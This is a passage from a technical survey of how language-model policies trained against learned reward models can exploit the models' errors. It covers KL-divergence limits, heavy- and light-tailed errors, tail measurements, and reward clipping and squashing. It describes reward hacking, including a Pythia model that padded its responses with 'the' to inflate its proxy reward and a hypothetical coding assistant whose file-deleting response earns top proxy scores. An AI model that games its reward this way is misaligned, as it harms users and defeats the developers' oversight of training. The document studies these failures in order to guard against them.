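for constants a and b that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to 6 nats, and it went on to predict results up to 10 nats. If the errors had been independent and normal, the true reward would have kept rising with the proxy reward, so some other kind of error must have been present.

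Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between error and true reward, because the open reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. Other theoretical work supports both explanations. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption that earlier proofs relied on and finds that the strong form can occur even with light tails.

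### The largest possible proxy gain

Since a positive guarantee depends on gaining a lot of proxy reward per nat, it matters how close real methods come to the best possible gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for that gain. If π is the optimal policy for penalty coefficient β, then

gain in proxy reward = β · (KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π))

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The proof starts from the optimal policy's log ratio, log(π/π₀) = U/β − log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for U and averaging over π's responses gives βD + β log Z. Averaging over π₀'s responses gives −β · KL(π₀‖π) + β log Z. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels β log Z and gives the formula.

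The gain can also be estimated using only samples from the reference policy. A researcher weights each sampled response by exp(U/β), then subtracts the plain average reward from the weighted average. A researcher who also knows each response's true reward can use the same weights to estimate the optimal policy's exploited error.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their formula disproves the earlier belief that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. It does not. For a normal reward with standard deviation σ_U, the optimal policy only shifts the mean, so the two KL divergences are equal, at σ_U²/(2β²) each, and the formula gives

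β · σ_U²/β² = σ_U²/β = σ_U√(2D)

which is the square-root limit exactly. The Jeffreys divergence does grow in proportion to D here, but reaching a larger D requires a smaller β, and β shrinks as 1/√D.

For rewards that are not normally distributed, the formula gives how far the best policy's gain falls below the limit. If a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a policy at 0.69 nats can always earn 1, for a gain of 0.5, while the square-root limit is 0.59. This is consistent with Mroueh's result, which claimed only an upper limit for sub-Gaussian rewards.

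Their experiments are more informative about training methods. They compared best-of-n with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on two tasks. They trained Zephyr-7B to answer safely on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and trained Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts on TL;DR. They used 10,000 samples per prompt to estimate the best possible gain, and tried 13 to 15 settings for each reinforcement-learning method on each task.

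| Largest gain in proxy reward | BeaverTails, up to 9.14 nats | TL;DR, up to 7.96 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated optimum | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n reached at least 98% of the optimum on both tasks, while GRPO reached 77% and 73%. PPO reached 75% on BeaverTails and 55% on TL;DR. The two best PPO runs on TL;DR were so noisy that the researchers left them out of their main comparison, and the run they used instead gained 0.187. These figures are based on the largest gain within each range of divergence, but the plotted PPO and GRPO runs were also well below the optimum at each divergence tested.

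At the top of the BeaverTails range, part of the agreement for best-of-n follows from the method. At 9.14 nats, just below the maximum of 9.21 for 10,000 reweighted samples, nearly all the weight is on the single best sample, which best-of-10,000 also picks. The agreement at smaller divergences is better evidence, and theory supports it. For normal rewards, best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations, and the most any policy can gain at the same divergence is 1.92.

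### What a shortfall in proxy reward means

Because σ√(2D) depends only on the distance and the error, each one-point drop in proxy reward at a given distance lowers the guaranteed true gain by one point. A run with less proxy reward has not necessarily exploited less error.

In the earlier example of two independent standard normals at 6.76 nats, raising the average of V by v and the average error by x requires at least (v² + x²)/2 nats. The best policy for the proxy gains 5.20 points, and can do so only by raising each average by 2.60. A run with 77% of that gain, GRPO's share on BeaverTails, has a proxy gain of 3.98, which can be reached with less than 6.76 nats. Its exploited error could be anything from 0.32 to 3.66, with the rest of the gain coming from V, so it can have exploited more error than the optimal policy. The limit guarantees this run a true gain of at least 0.31, just under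 the smallest it could have, 0.32.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored their models with the same reward model that they had optimized, so their results don't show where in such an interval a run falls. Gao and colleagues had a separate stand-in for the true reward. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, but the true rewards at that point were fairly similar. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and true reward and later peaked at a higher true reward. Much of its extra divergence probably went into changes that affect neither reward, and Gao and colleagues point out that such changes are always possible.

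When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the proxy reward at a given divergence went up, but the true reward showed no measurable improvement. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The additional proxy reward in those runs was essentially all exploited error. It would still have raised the guaranteed true gain by the same amount, because the guarantee is the proxy gain minus the largest exploited error possible at that divergence.

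## What has been measured about the tails of reward models

To use the square-root limit, a developer needs a value of σ for the proxy error under the reference policy. Most published studies measure rewards rather than errors, and their samples are too small to show the far tail. If the tail is heavy enough, the KL divergence does not limit the exploited error.

### What a heavy tail allows

Theorem 1 in Kwa and colleagues is the result, mentioned earlier, that a heavy-tailed error lets a policy gain an arbitrarily large average error at an arbitrarily small divergence. To prove it, suppose the error has mean 0 and exceeds t with probability G(t). Choose a target c, scale up the part of the distribution above t until its total probability is c/t, and scale the rest down. This moves a probability of c/t − G(t) from errors that average less than zero to errors above t, so the average rises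 by more than c − t·G(t). The last term vanishes as t grows, because the mean is finite. The divergence is at most

(c/t) · log(1/G(t))

Under a heavy tail, log(1/G(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. With an exponential tail, G(t) = e^(−t), it stays at c nats for every t. With a normal tail it grows with t, so raising the average by concentrating on more extreme errors takes more KL divergence.

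To turn this distribution of errors into a policy, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each response by one factor if its value exceeds t and by another if it doesn't. The relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between the two distributions of values. If the true reward is light-tailed, a small divergence also keeps the average true reward near its starting value, so the proxy reward can be very large while the responses are no better than before.

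To produce this kind of failure deliberately, they trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, with PPO. They used a reward model as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. The proxy reward passed one billion, and the model filled its responses with "the". This shows that training can find such a policy, but they had built the error themselves.

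Best-of-n is less vulnerable, since it cannot make any response more than n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), which is a heavy tail when θ is below 1. The reward that best-of-n can gain then grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ), or (log n)² when θ = ½.

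The true reward can still fall when the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with the true reward independent of the error and with twice its standard deviation. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising. With heavy-tailed lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then declined, usually from an n of about 100 or 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, selection never noticeably improved the true reward.

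### Light-tailed is weaker than sub-Gaussian

Theorem 2 in Kwa and colleagues covers light tails. If the divergence is bounded, so is the average gain, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. Their proof uses exponential tilting, but the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives a quick one. For any positive λ at which ψ(λ) is finite, the exploited error is at most (D + ψ(λ))/λ. For small D, setting λ = √D makes this bound √D + ψ(√D)/√D. Both terms go to zero as D does, the second because ψ and its slope are zero at the origin.

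A light tail requires ψ to be finite only for some positive λ, whereas the sub-Gaussian condition must hold for every positive λ. The exponential error with mean 1 from the earlier example is light-tailed but has no finite σ. At 40 nats, a policy can raise the average error by 43.8 points, while the square-root limit would give 8.9 if σ were replaced by the error's standard deviation of 1. So evidence that a tail is light does not establish the square-root limit, even if the evidence is about the error.

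### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens and text of up to 133 tokens that Llama 2 7B-chat wrote at temperature 1.

The tails were judged mainly with Q–Q plots and the Hill estimator. A Q–Q plot shows the sorted rewards against the values expected from a chosen distribution, and a straight line means a good match. The Hill estimator takes the k highest rewards, divides each by the (k+1)th highest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the probability that a reward exceeds x falls as x^(−1/ξ), the estimate settles near ξ over a range of k.

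| Reward model | Text scored | Sample | Q–Q plots | Hill estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | 30,000 | Close to normal | None given |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | 30,000 | Heavier than normal, and unclear against an exponential | About 0.20 in part of the range, unstable elsewhere |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Llama responses | 16,000 | Close to normal, and lighter than exponential | Never settles |

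Kwa and colleagues conclude that the rewards are consistent with light tails, though they call Starling's result on random tokens ambiguous. They give more weight to the Llama responses because training would not start from a policy that emits random tokens. The Llama responses still differ from ordinary use, since each began from five random tokens rather than a user's request.

The Hill estimates are hard to interpret for a reward model because the estimator uses ratios of scores, and the zero point of those scores is arbitrary. Scores of 2.2 and 2, for example, have a log ratio of 0.095. Adding 8 points to every score lowers that log ratio to 0.020 without changing the shape of the tail. An estimate of 0.20, which taken at face value means a heavy tail that falls as 1/x⁵, therefore depends partly on where the zero point is.

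### The adversarial search

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token strings that Starling scores highly. Their method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly replaces tokens in a string, using the reward's gradient to pick promising replacements. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on strings of 133 tokens.

The best string is the one in the 13.35-nat policy described earlier. It scored 2.24, and their arithmetic implies an average of −0.33 for Llama's own responses. Its log-probability was −1,339.7, so writing it 1% of the time costs

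0.01 · (1,339.7 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats

and gains 0.01 · 2.57, or about 0.026 points. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could restrict itself to the best one in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which would raise the reward far more.

Any known response gives a lower bound on σ, because the limit has to hold for a policy that always writes it. For a response with original probability q,

σ ≥ (its value − the average value) / √(2 log(1/q))

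For the string found here, the right-hand side gives a lower bound of 2.57/51.8, or 0.05, on the σ of the reward. This is so small that it barely constrains σ. The search maximized reward and ignored probability, so it found a string that Llama would practically never write. A search that maximized the whole fraction would be a better test of the square-root limit. It could still only raise the lower bound, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find a heavier tail.

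### From reward to error

All of these measurements are of the proxy reward U. A light-tailed U makes a light-tailed error X plausible, since a huge error would normally produce a huge reward. But we can infer little about the size of σ from a light-tailed U. Suppose the proxy and true rewards both have standard normal distributions. The histogram of U is the same whether they are perfectly correlated, which makes the error always zero, or perfectly opposed, which makes it normal with σ = 2.

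The σ of the error is at most the σ of U plus the σ of V, whether or not U and V are independent. This bound cannot certify an improvement, because the guaranteed true gain can be positive only if the error's σ is smaller than the σ of U, and the bound is always at least as large as the σ of U. A developer has to learn about the error itself by comparing scores with the true reward on the same responses.

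### What a finite sample can show

Even a perfect record of the error on 16,000 responses could miss rare kinds of error. One with a probability of one in 50,000 has a 73% chance of not appearing in the sample, yet a policy can make it certain with a KL divergence of 10.8 nats. For a probability of one in 16,000, the divergence is 9.7 nats. If some kind of error never appears in the sample, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about one in 5,300, and that making it certain would take at least 8.6 nats.

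An event missing from the sample can largely determine σ. Suppose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, except that one response in 50,000 triggers a bug worth 20 points. The lower bound above then gives σ ≥ 4.3, but a developer whose sample lacks the bug would estimate σ at about 1. A larger bug would raise σ further and be no easier to find. If a policy could make an event certain at divergence D, a developer needs e^D samples to see that event once on average. That is about 860 samples at 6.76 nats, the divergence of the GPT-2 model tuned on film reviews, and 2.4 × 10¹⁷ at 40 nats.

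Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw this effect when they estimated the largest reward gain at each divergence. With 10 or 100 samples per prompt, the estimates were too low and did not reach the larger divergences. The curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincided over most of the range. This agreement is reassuring at moderate divergences, but neither curve can include rewards that did not appear in its samples.

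With bounded rewards, a developer can at least estimate the root-mean-square error from samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the proxy instead of the true reward is at most a constant times this error. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the constant is about five billion times the standard deviation of the true reward, but the loss can never exceed 2.

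Samples are more useful for best-of-n than for a trained policy. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two scorers differ only in the quality of the top fraction δ of responses, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. For best-of-16 and the top one in 16,000, that is 0.1% of the range. A trained policy at the same divergence as best-of-16 (1.84 nats) could choose from that top group about 25% of the time. The paper adds that no pool of samples can show what happens when n is larger than the pool, because a rare heavy-tailed component can leave the observed curve unchanged.

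### Why structure does not settle it

A reward model's final linear layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last internal vector. Because of this layer, Mroueh rejected the assumption that the reward is bounded and instead assumed that its tails are sub-Gaussian, without measuring them.

In a real model that sum has a maximum, because the context window is finite, so σ is finite too. Many language models also rescale the last vector to a roughly fixed length before the final layer, which limits the reward directly. But the resulting range is far too wide to give a useful limit on the gain. For example, if the vector has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and is rescaled to length 64, the reward could lie up to 64 standard deviations from its mean in either direction. Hoeffding's lemma would then give a σ of 64 standard deviations, and the limit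 on the gain at 6.76 nats would be 235 standard deviations.

This range also covers only the learned reward, while the range of the error depends on the true reward as well, and preference training does little to keep the two rewards close. As in the earlier example of helpful answers and refusals, a reward model can add any constant to one group of responses without changing its training loss if the data never compare that group with the others. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list other ways this can happen, such as never comparing step-by-step solutions with direct answers, or responses that use a search tool with responses that do not.

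Even a modest offset in the reward can substantially change the optimal policy. If the reward is 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, then at a penalty coefficient of 0.1 the error alone multiplies the policy's odds of the first group over the second by e⁴, or about 55.

Comparing the groups directly would determine the offset between them only loosely if one group nearly always wins. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the loss on a comparison depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The loss is 0.0067 when the preferred response is 5 points ahead and 0.00005 when it is 10 points ahead. An error that widens the gap from 5 points to 10 therefore lowers the loss, which training minimizes, by less than 0.007.

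### Measurements since 2024

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) gives the clearest recent measurement of a reward tail. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completed each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times, and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the results. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. This supports a sub-Gaussian reward out to the limit of the sample, about one response in 5,000, or 8.5 nats. The evidence covers only two starting points and one reward model, and it does not show how many of the high scores were deserved.

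*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives reasons to distrust finer conclusions about tails. Zhou measured the toxicity of text from Qwen2.5-3B and estimated the tail index ξ, the quantity that the Hill estimator targets, by fitting a standard curve to the highest 5% of scores. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the sample passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a true difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 scores in the top 5%, or 31,400 prompts.

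The choice of scale can also make a tail look heavier than it is. The toxicity scores were probabilities, so they could not exceed 1. Yet the estimates of ξ for four models ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, which would normally mean a very heavy tail. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and looked at the top 1%, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index separately for each prompt, using rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its index describes how scores cluster near the maximum, so a high value is compatible with the rewards being bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian. Tail estimates also depend on how many top scores they include, because too few make the estimate noisy and too many bring in the body of the distribution.

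Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted such a curve nor checked whether their estimates were stable. But even measuring the tail index ξ as exactly zero would not show whether the square-root limit applies. Normal and exponential distributions have a tail index of zero, and so does the lognormal, which is heavy-tailed by Kwa and colleagues' own definition.

Researchers can extrapolate beyond their samples if they assume that the tail continues smoothly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for the probability that a query elicits an undesired behaviour, by fitting a straight line to the extreme quantiles on logarithmic scales. Its forecasts were often accurate. But a smooth fit cannot predict errors from a separate cause that has not appeared in the samples, such as the 20-point bug above.

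Gui and colleagues come closest to measuring the error, because they compare reward scores with verified correctness. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt to test 13 reward models on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. Choosing the program that a Starling 7B model scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random, although Kwa and colleagues had found a Starling 7B model's rewards to be close to normally distributed. With Nemotron-340B, a much larger reward model, the drop was 7.6 points.

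These failures occurred at no more than 2.5 nats, so they do not require a rare or extreme error. Gui and colleagues show in simulations that normal errors can cause the same failures if they vary most among bad responses, because the highest scores then go mainly to bad responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. Their measure uses only the ranking of the scores, so it can detect harmful selection but cannot estimate σ.

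A more direct test of the tail uses incorrect answers to the same prompt. Their true reward is constant, so all the variation in their scores is error. A developer can plot the logarithm of the fraction of these answers that score above each level. The curve keeps steepening if the error has a normal tail, approaches a straight line if the tail is exponential, and flattens if it is heavy. With 256 incorrect answers, the curve stops at a fraction of one in 256, and a policy can make an event that rare certain with a KL divergence of 5.5 nats.

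## What clipping and squashing do to the assumptions

Developers cannot determine from samples how heavy a reward model's tails are, so they often bound the reward themselves. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. One caps scores at 5. Another clips each score to within one standard deviation of a running mean. The paper's own method uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which squashes all numbers to between 0 and 1.

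Bounding the proxy reward U at both ends gives it a finite range, B_U. But the square-root limit requires the error, U − V, to be bounded or sub-Gaussian, and that also depends on the true reward V.

### Whether the error becomes bounded

If V is also bounded, the error is bounded and the theorem applies without any assumption about tails. For example, V is bounded if it is the probability that a person would prefer the response to some alternative. If U lies between a and b and V lies between c and d, the error U − V lies between a − d and b − c. Its range B is at most B_U + B_V, where B_V is the range of V, so Hoeffding's lemma gives a σ of at most (B_U + B_V)/2. The ranges alone are still not enough to guarantee an improvement, because that requires B to be smaller than B_U.

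If V has a minimum but no maximum, the error has a maximum and a long lower tail. Only the upper tail matters for how much the average error can increase, so the bound still holds for some finite σ as long as V has finite variance.

The danger arises when the true reward V can be arbitrarily low. Suppose the proxy U scores a coding assistant's responses between 0 and 1, and one in a million responses from π₀ deletes the user's files but scores 1, while its true reward is −1,000. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats from π₀. It loses about 10 points of true reward on average, while its average proxy reward changes by at most 0.01. The error on that response is 1,001 points, and clipping U to a narrower range within [0, 1] cannot bring it below 1,000, because nearly all of it comes from V.

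If the lower tail of V is heavy, the heavy-tail theorem applies to −V, and some policies arbitrarily close to π₀ have arbitrarily low average true reward. If V is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_V, the square-root limit still holds, with σ at most σ_V + B_U/2.

A developer could also clip V, counting every true reward below −10 as −10. Clipping both rewards at the same thresholds never increases the size of the error on any response, because it never moves two numbers further apart. The theorem then holds for the clipped true reward instead of V. Replacing responses worth −10 with responses worth −1,000 leaves the clipped true reward unchanged, which is acceptable only if the developer regards all failures below −10 as equally bad.

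### Errors that clipping creates

A ceiling on the proxy lowers the score of every response whose true reward exceeds it, even if the original proxy was perfect. Suppose U = V, both have a standard normal distribution under π₀, and the developer caps U at 1. About 16% of responses reach the cap. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches π₀ restricted to these responses. This limiting policy has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from π₀ and gains 1.08 in proxy reward and 1.53 in true reward. Without the ceiling, the best policy at the same divergence would gain 1.92 in both.

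The exploited error here is negative, at −0.44, so the guarantee remains valid, but training no longer distinguishes a response worth 3 from one worth 1. Some policies do exploit the new error. If π₀ divides its responses equally between one worth 3 and one worth 10, a ceiling of 3 gives both the same score. A policy that always gives the worse response then lowers the true reward by 3.5 without changing the proxy. The clipped reward provides no incentive for or against this change.

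A floor has the opposite effect, because it overrates very bad outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and with clipped rewards the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Suppose the unclipped reward is the daily return and has no error. One strategy earns 1 every day, while another earns 2 on 99% of days and loses 500 on the rest. Their average returns are 1 and −3.02. With daily rewards clipped to between −2 and 2, the averages become 1 and 1.96, so training would favour the strategy that loses money.

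Clipping can be harmless if the original reward was not the real goal. Kwa and colleagues mention Atari games, where researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, so an agent earns the same reward for gaining 10 points as for gaining 400.

Squashing also makes constant errors matter. Without squashing, a constant added to all the scores for a prompt has no effect on training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that any nonlinear transformation is sensitive to the constant. For example, scores of 0 and 2 become 0.50 and 0.88 under the sigmoid, a difference of 0.38. If the reward model adds 10 to both scores, the difference after squashing shrinks to 0.00004, and training barely favors the higher-scoring response. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference response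 to the same prompt before transforming the reward, as do Fu and colleagues.

### The same choices in smaller units

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three responses score 1, 3 and 10. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.731, 0.953 and 0.99995. The order is the same, so best-of-n still picks the third response.

But the measured σ becomes much smaller. Suppose the three responses are equally likely under π₀ and equally poor, so that all the variation in their scores is error. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n chooses the third response approaches 1, and its KL divergence from π₀ approaches log 3, or about 1.10 nats.

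| Scores | σ from Hoeffding's lemma | Proxy gain | Limit on exploited error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 10 | 4.5 | 5.33 | 6.67 | −1.34 |
| 0.731, 0.953, 0.99995 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.199 | −0.094 |

Squashing reduced σ by 97%, but the policy is the same and the true gain is zero in both rows. Reporting only the smaller σ or the smaller limit would give a false impression of progress.

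Clipping at 3 changes what best-of-n chooses, because the second and third responses now tie. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it chooses each of them half the time. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the response that scored 10 deserved it.

Ties at a ceiling also limit how far best-of-n can move from the reference policy. If a fraction q of the reference policy's responses reach the ceiling, best-of-n with random tie-breaking makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that policy. D is therefore at most log(1/q), however large n is. If 15% of responses reach the ceiling, this limit is 1.90 nats. Rounding can create such ties unintentionally. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the sigmoid of any score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1.

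Replacing each score with its percentile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt also bounds the reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses this transformation for training. If the scores vary continuously, the new reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under π₀, however heavy the original tail was. Best-of-n again picks the same responses. The sub-Gaussian parameter of a uniform reward is 0.289, the same as its standard deviation. After the transformation, an excellent reward model and a random number generator would both have this value, so it gives no information about the error.

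### Why the size of the scores matters in penalized training

Penalized training depends on the differences between scores as well as their order. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a reward model gives one response a 99% chance of beating a reference response and another 99.9%. With raw Bradley–Terry rewards and a penalty coefficient of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Wang and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the sigmoid of the centred reward, which reduces the factor to 1.01. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

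Squashing may have some of its effect only because it changes the scale of the reward. Dividing every reward by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by 10. Fu and colleagues include a method that rescales rewards by their running minimum and maximum. At any moment, this method changes only the zero point and the scale, so a suitable β could have the same effect on the optimal policy.

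Unlike any choice of β, a true ceiling can keep the policy from exploiting an extreme score while still letting it favor better ordinary responses. Suppose ordinary responses score uniformly between 0 and 1, and one response in a million triggers a bug and scores 1,000. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that response practically every time. Raising β to 100 reduces its probability to about 2%, but the policy then barely distinguishes between ordinary responses, changing their relative odds by at most 1%.

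With a ceiling of 1 and β = 0.1, the bug's probability rises only from one in a million to ten in a million, while the average score of ordinary responses rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The buggy response still scores among the best, so the error remains, but the ceiling works here because the bug is rare. If 5% of responses reached the ceiling by padding, the optimal policy would give padded responses 34% of the time.

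Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model fits their preferences only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then never gives the losing response, whatever the KL coefficient β is. A small dataset can suggest such certainty by chance. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent comparisons have a 51% chance of all favouring it.

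Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recommend rewarding a bounded function of the preference probability, such as the probability itself, to keep the penalty effective. They note that reward models in ordinary RLHF tend to underfit, which keeps their rewards finite in practice. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### How far the optimal policy can move

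A bounded reward also limits D before training starts. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, writes the exact solution of the penalized objective as

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = (U(y) − c)/β, with c = β log E_π₀[exp(U/β)]

The constant c is the same for every response to a prompt, so all the log ratios lie in an interval of width B_U/β. They cannot all be positive or all be negative, because the probabilities under each policy sum to one. The interval therefore contains zero, and no log ratio exceeds its width. Since D is the average log ratio under π,

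D ≤ B_U/β

When β is large compared with B_U, a different argument gives a smaller cap. Let Z be the log ratio of a response drawn from π. The average of exp(−Z) is the sum of π(y) · π₀(y)/π(y) over all responses, which is 1. Applying Hoeffding's lemma with λ = −1 gives

0 = log E_π[exp(−Z)] ≤ −D + (B_U/β)²/8

and therefore

D ≤ B_U²/(8β²)

*A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* (Rogers and Steinke, 2021) applies these two arguments to a method of protecting private data that also chooses outputs with exponentially weighted probabilities. The quadratic cap is the smaller one when B_U/β is below 8.

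The same reasoning bounds the divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π), by B_U²/(8β²). The optimal policy's proxy gain is β times the sum of the two divergences, by the formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, so

proxy gain ≤ B_U²/(4β)

The gain also cannot exceed B_U, so this formula adds nothing once β is below B_U/4.

### Policies that are not optimal

Real training does not reach the exact optimum. Zhang's lemma gives the cost of missing it: a policy's penalized score falls short of the best possible score by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. A weaker condition than optimality is enough for a cap on D. Suppose only that the trained policy scores at least as well as π₀ on the penalized objective. Its proxy gain is then at least βD. The square-root limit applied to U bounds the same gain by B_U√(D/2), so βD ≤ B_U√(D/2), and

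D ≤ B_U²/(2β²)

This is four times the quadratic cap for the optimal policy. Such a policy also satisfies D ≤ B_U/β, because its gain cannot exceed B_U. The next table uses B_U = 1 and the smaller available cap. The last column gives the optimal policy's actual divergence when the reward is uniform under π₀, as it is after the percentile transformation.

| β | Cap on D for the optimal policy | Cap on D for any policy scoring at least as well as π₀ | Actual D of the optimal policy, uniform reward |
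|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 2.00 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 200 | 4.30 |

At β = 0.5, the optimal policy is within 0.5 nats of π₀ for any reward with this range. At β = 0.05, the cap of 20 nats is ten times the divergence for a uniform reward. The cap is this loose because it must also hold for rewards that are rarely high. For example, if one response in about 25 million scores 1 and the rest score 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 is 16 nats from π₀.

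Fu and colleagues use the settings in the bottom row for their first set of experiments, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.005. These settings cap the KL divergence at 200 nats, which is far too high to be useful. Methods such as DAPO, which have bounded rewards but no KL penalty, have no such cap.

These caps turn the square-root limit into one a developer can calculate in advance. The exploited error is at most σB_U/(2β) for the optimal policy, and at most σB_U/β for any policy that scores at least as well as π₀. With σ = 0.1, B_U = 1 and β = 0.5, these limits are 0.1 and 0.2. The value of σ must apply to the error of the clipped or squashed reward.

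The cap on the log ratio also helps when V can be arbitrarily low. The optimal policy makes no response more than exp(B_U/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, which is 7.4 times at β = 0.5. In the coding example, the probability of the response that deletes files can rise from one in a million to at most 7.4 in a million, so the added loss of true reward is at most about 0.006 points. At β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, which is too large to give this protection.

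### A ceiling without a floor

The log-sigmoid reward of Wang and colleagues never exceeds 0 but has no minimum, so B_U may be very large. The upper limit alone is still enough to bound D. Zhang shows that c equals the reference policy's average reward plus β · KL(π₀‖π), so c is never below that average. The log ratio of any response, and therefore D, is at most the gap between the average reward and the upper limit, divided by β.

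For the helpfulness reward, Wang and colleagues centre the scores at the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses. If the raw scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average log-sigmoid reward is about −1.43, so the cap on D is about 1.43/β. A ceiling on the raw score gives the same kind of cap.

### Soft best-of-n

The caps also apply to soft best-of-n, which chooses one of n responses with probability proportional to exp(U/τ). For rewards between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues derive a bound that approaches R/τ as n grows. This is the linear cap with the temperature τ in place of β.

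At high temperatures, Rogers and Steinke's argument gives a much smaller bound. Soft selection favours a response with the highest score over one with the lowest by a factor of at most exp(R/τ), even after averaging over the other samples. The log ratios between the selected and reference distributions therefore lie in an interval of width R/τ, so D is at most R²/(8τ²) for every n. With 16 samples and τ = R, this is 0.125 nats, compared with 0.90 from Aminian and colleagues' bound.

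### Squashing each reward or the average reward

Kwa and colleagues remark that a bounded reward function prevents the heavy-tail failure, in which a policy gains an enormous average reward while barely moving from π₀. If all rewards lie within a range of B_U, raising the probability of some responses by p can raise the average by at most pB_U, so a large gain requires moving a lot of probability.

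They also warn against squashing the average reward instead of each response's reward. The objective in that case is

sigmoid(E_π[U]) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The paper's printed formula adds the KL term, but the paper describes that term as a penalty, so the sign should be a minus. If the error is heavy-tailed, all near-optimal policies under the corrected objective have almost no gain in true reward.

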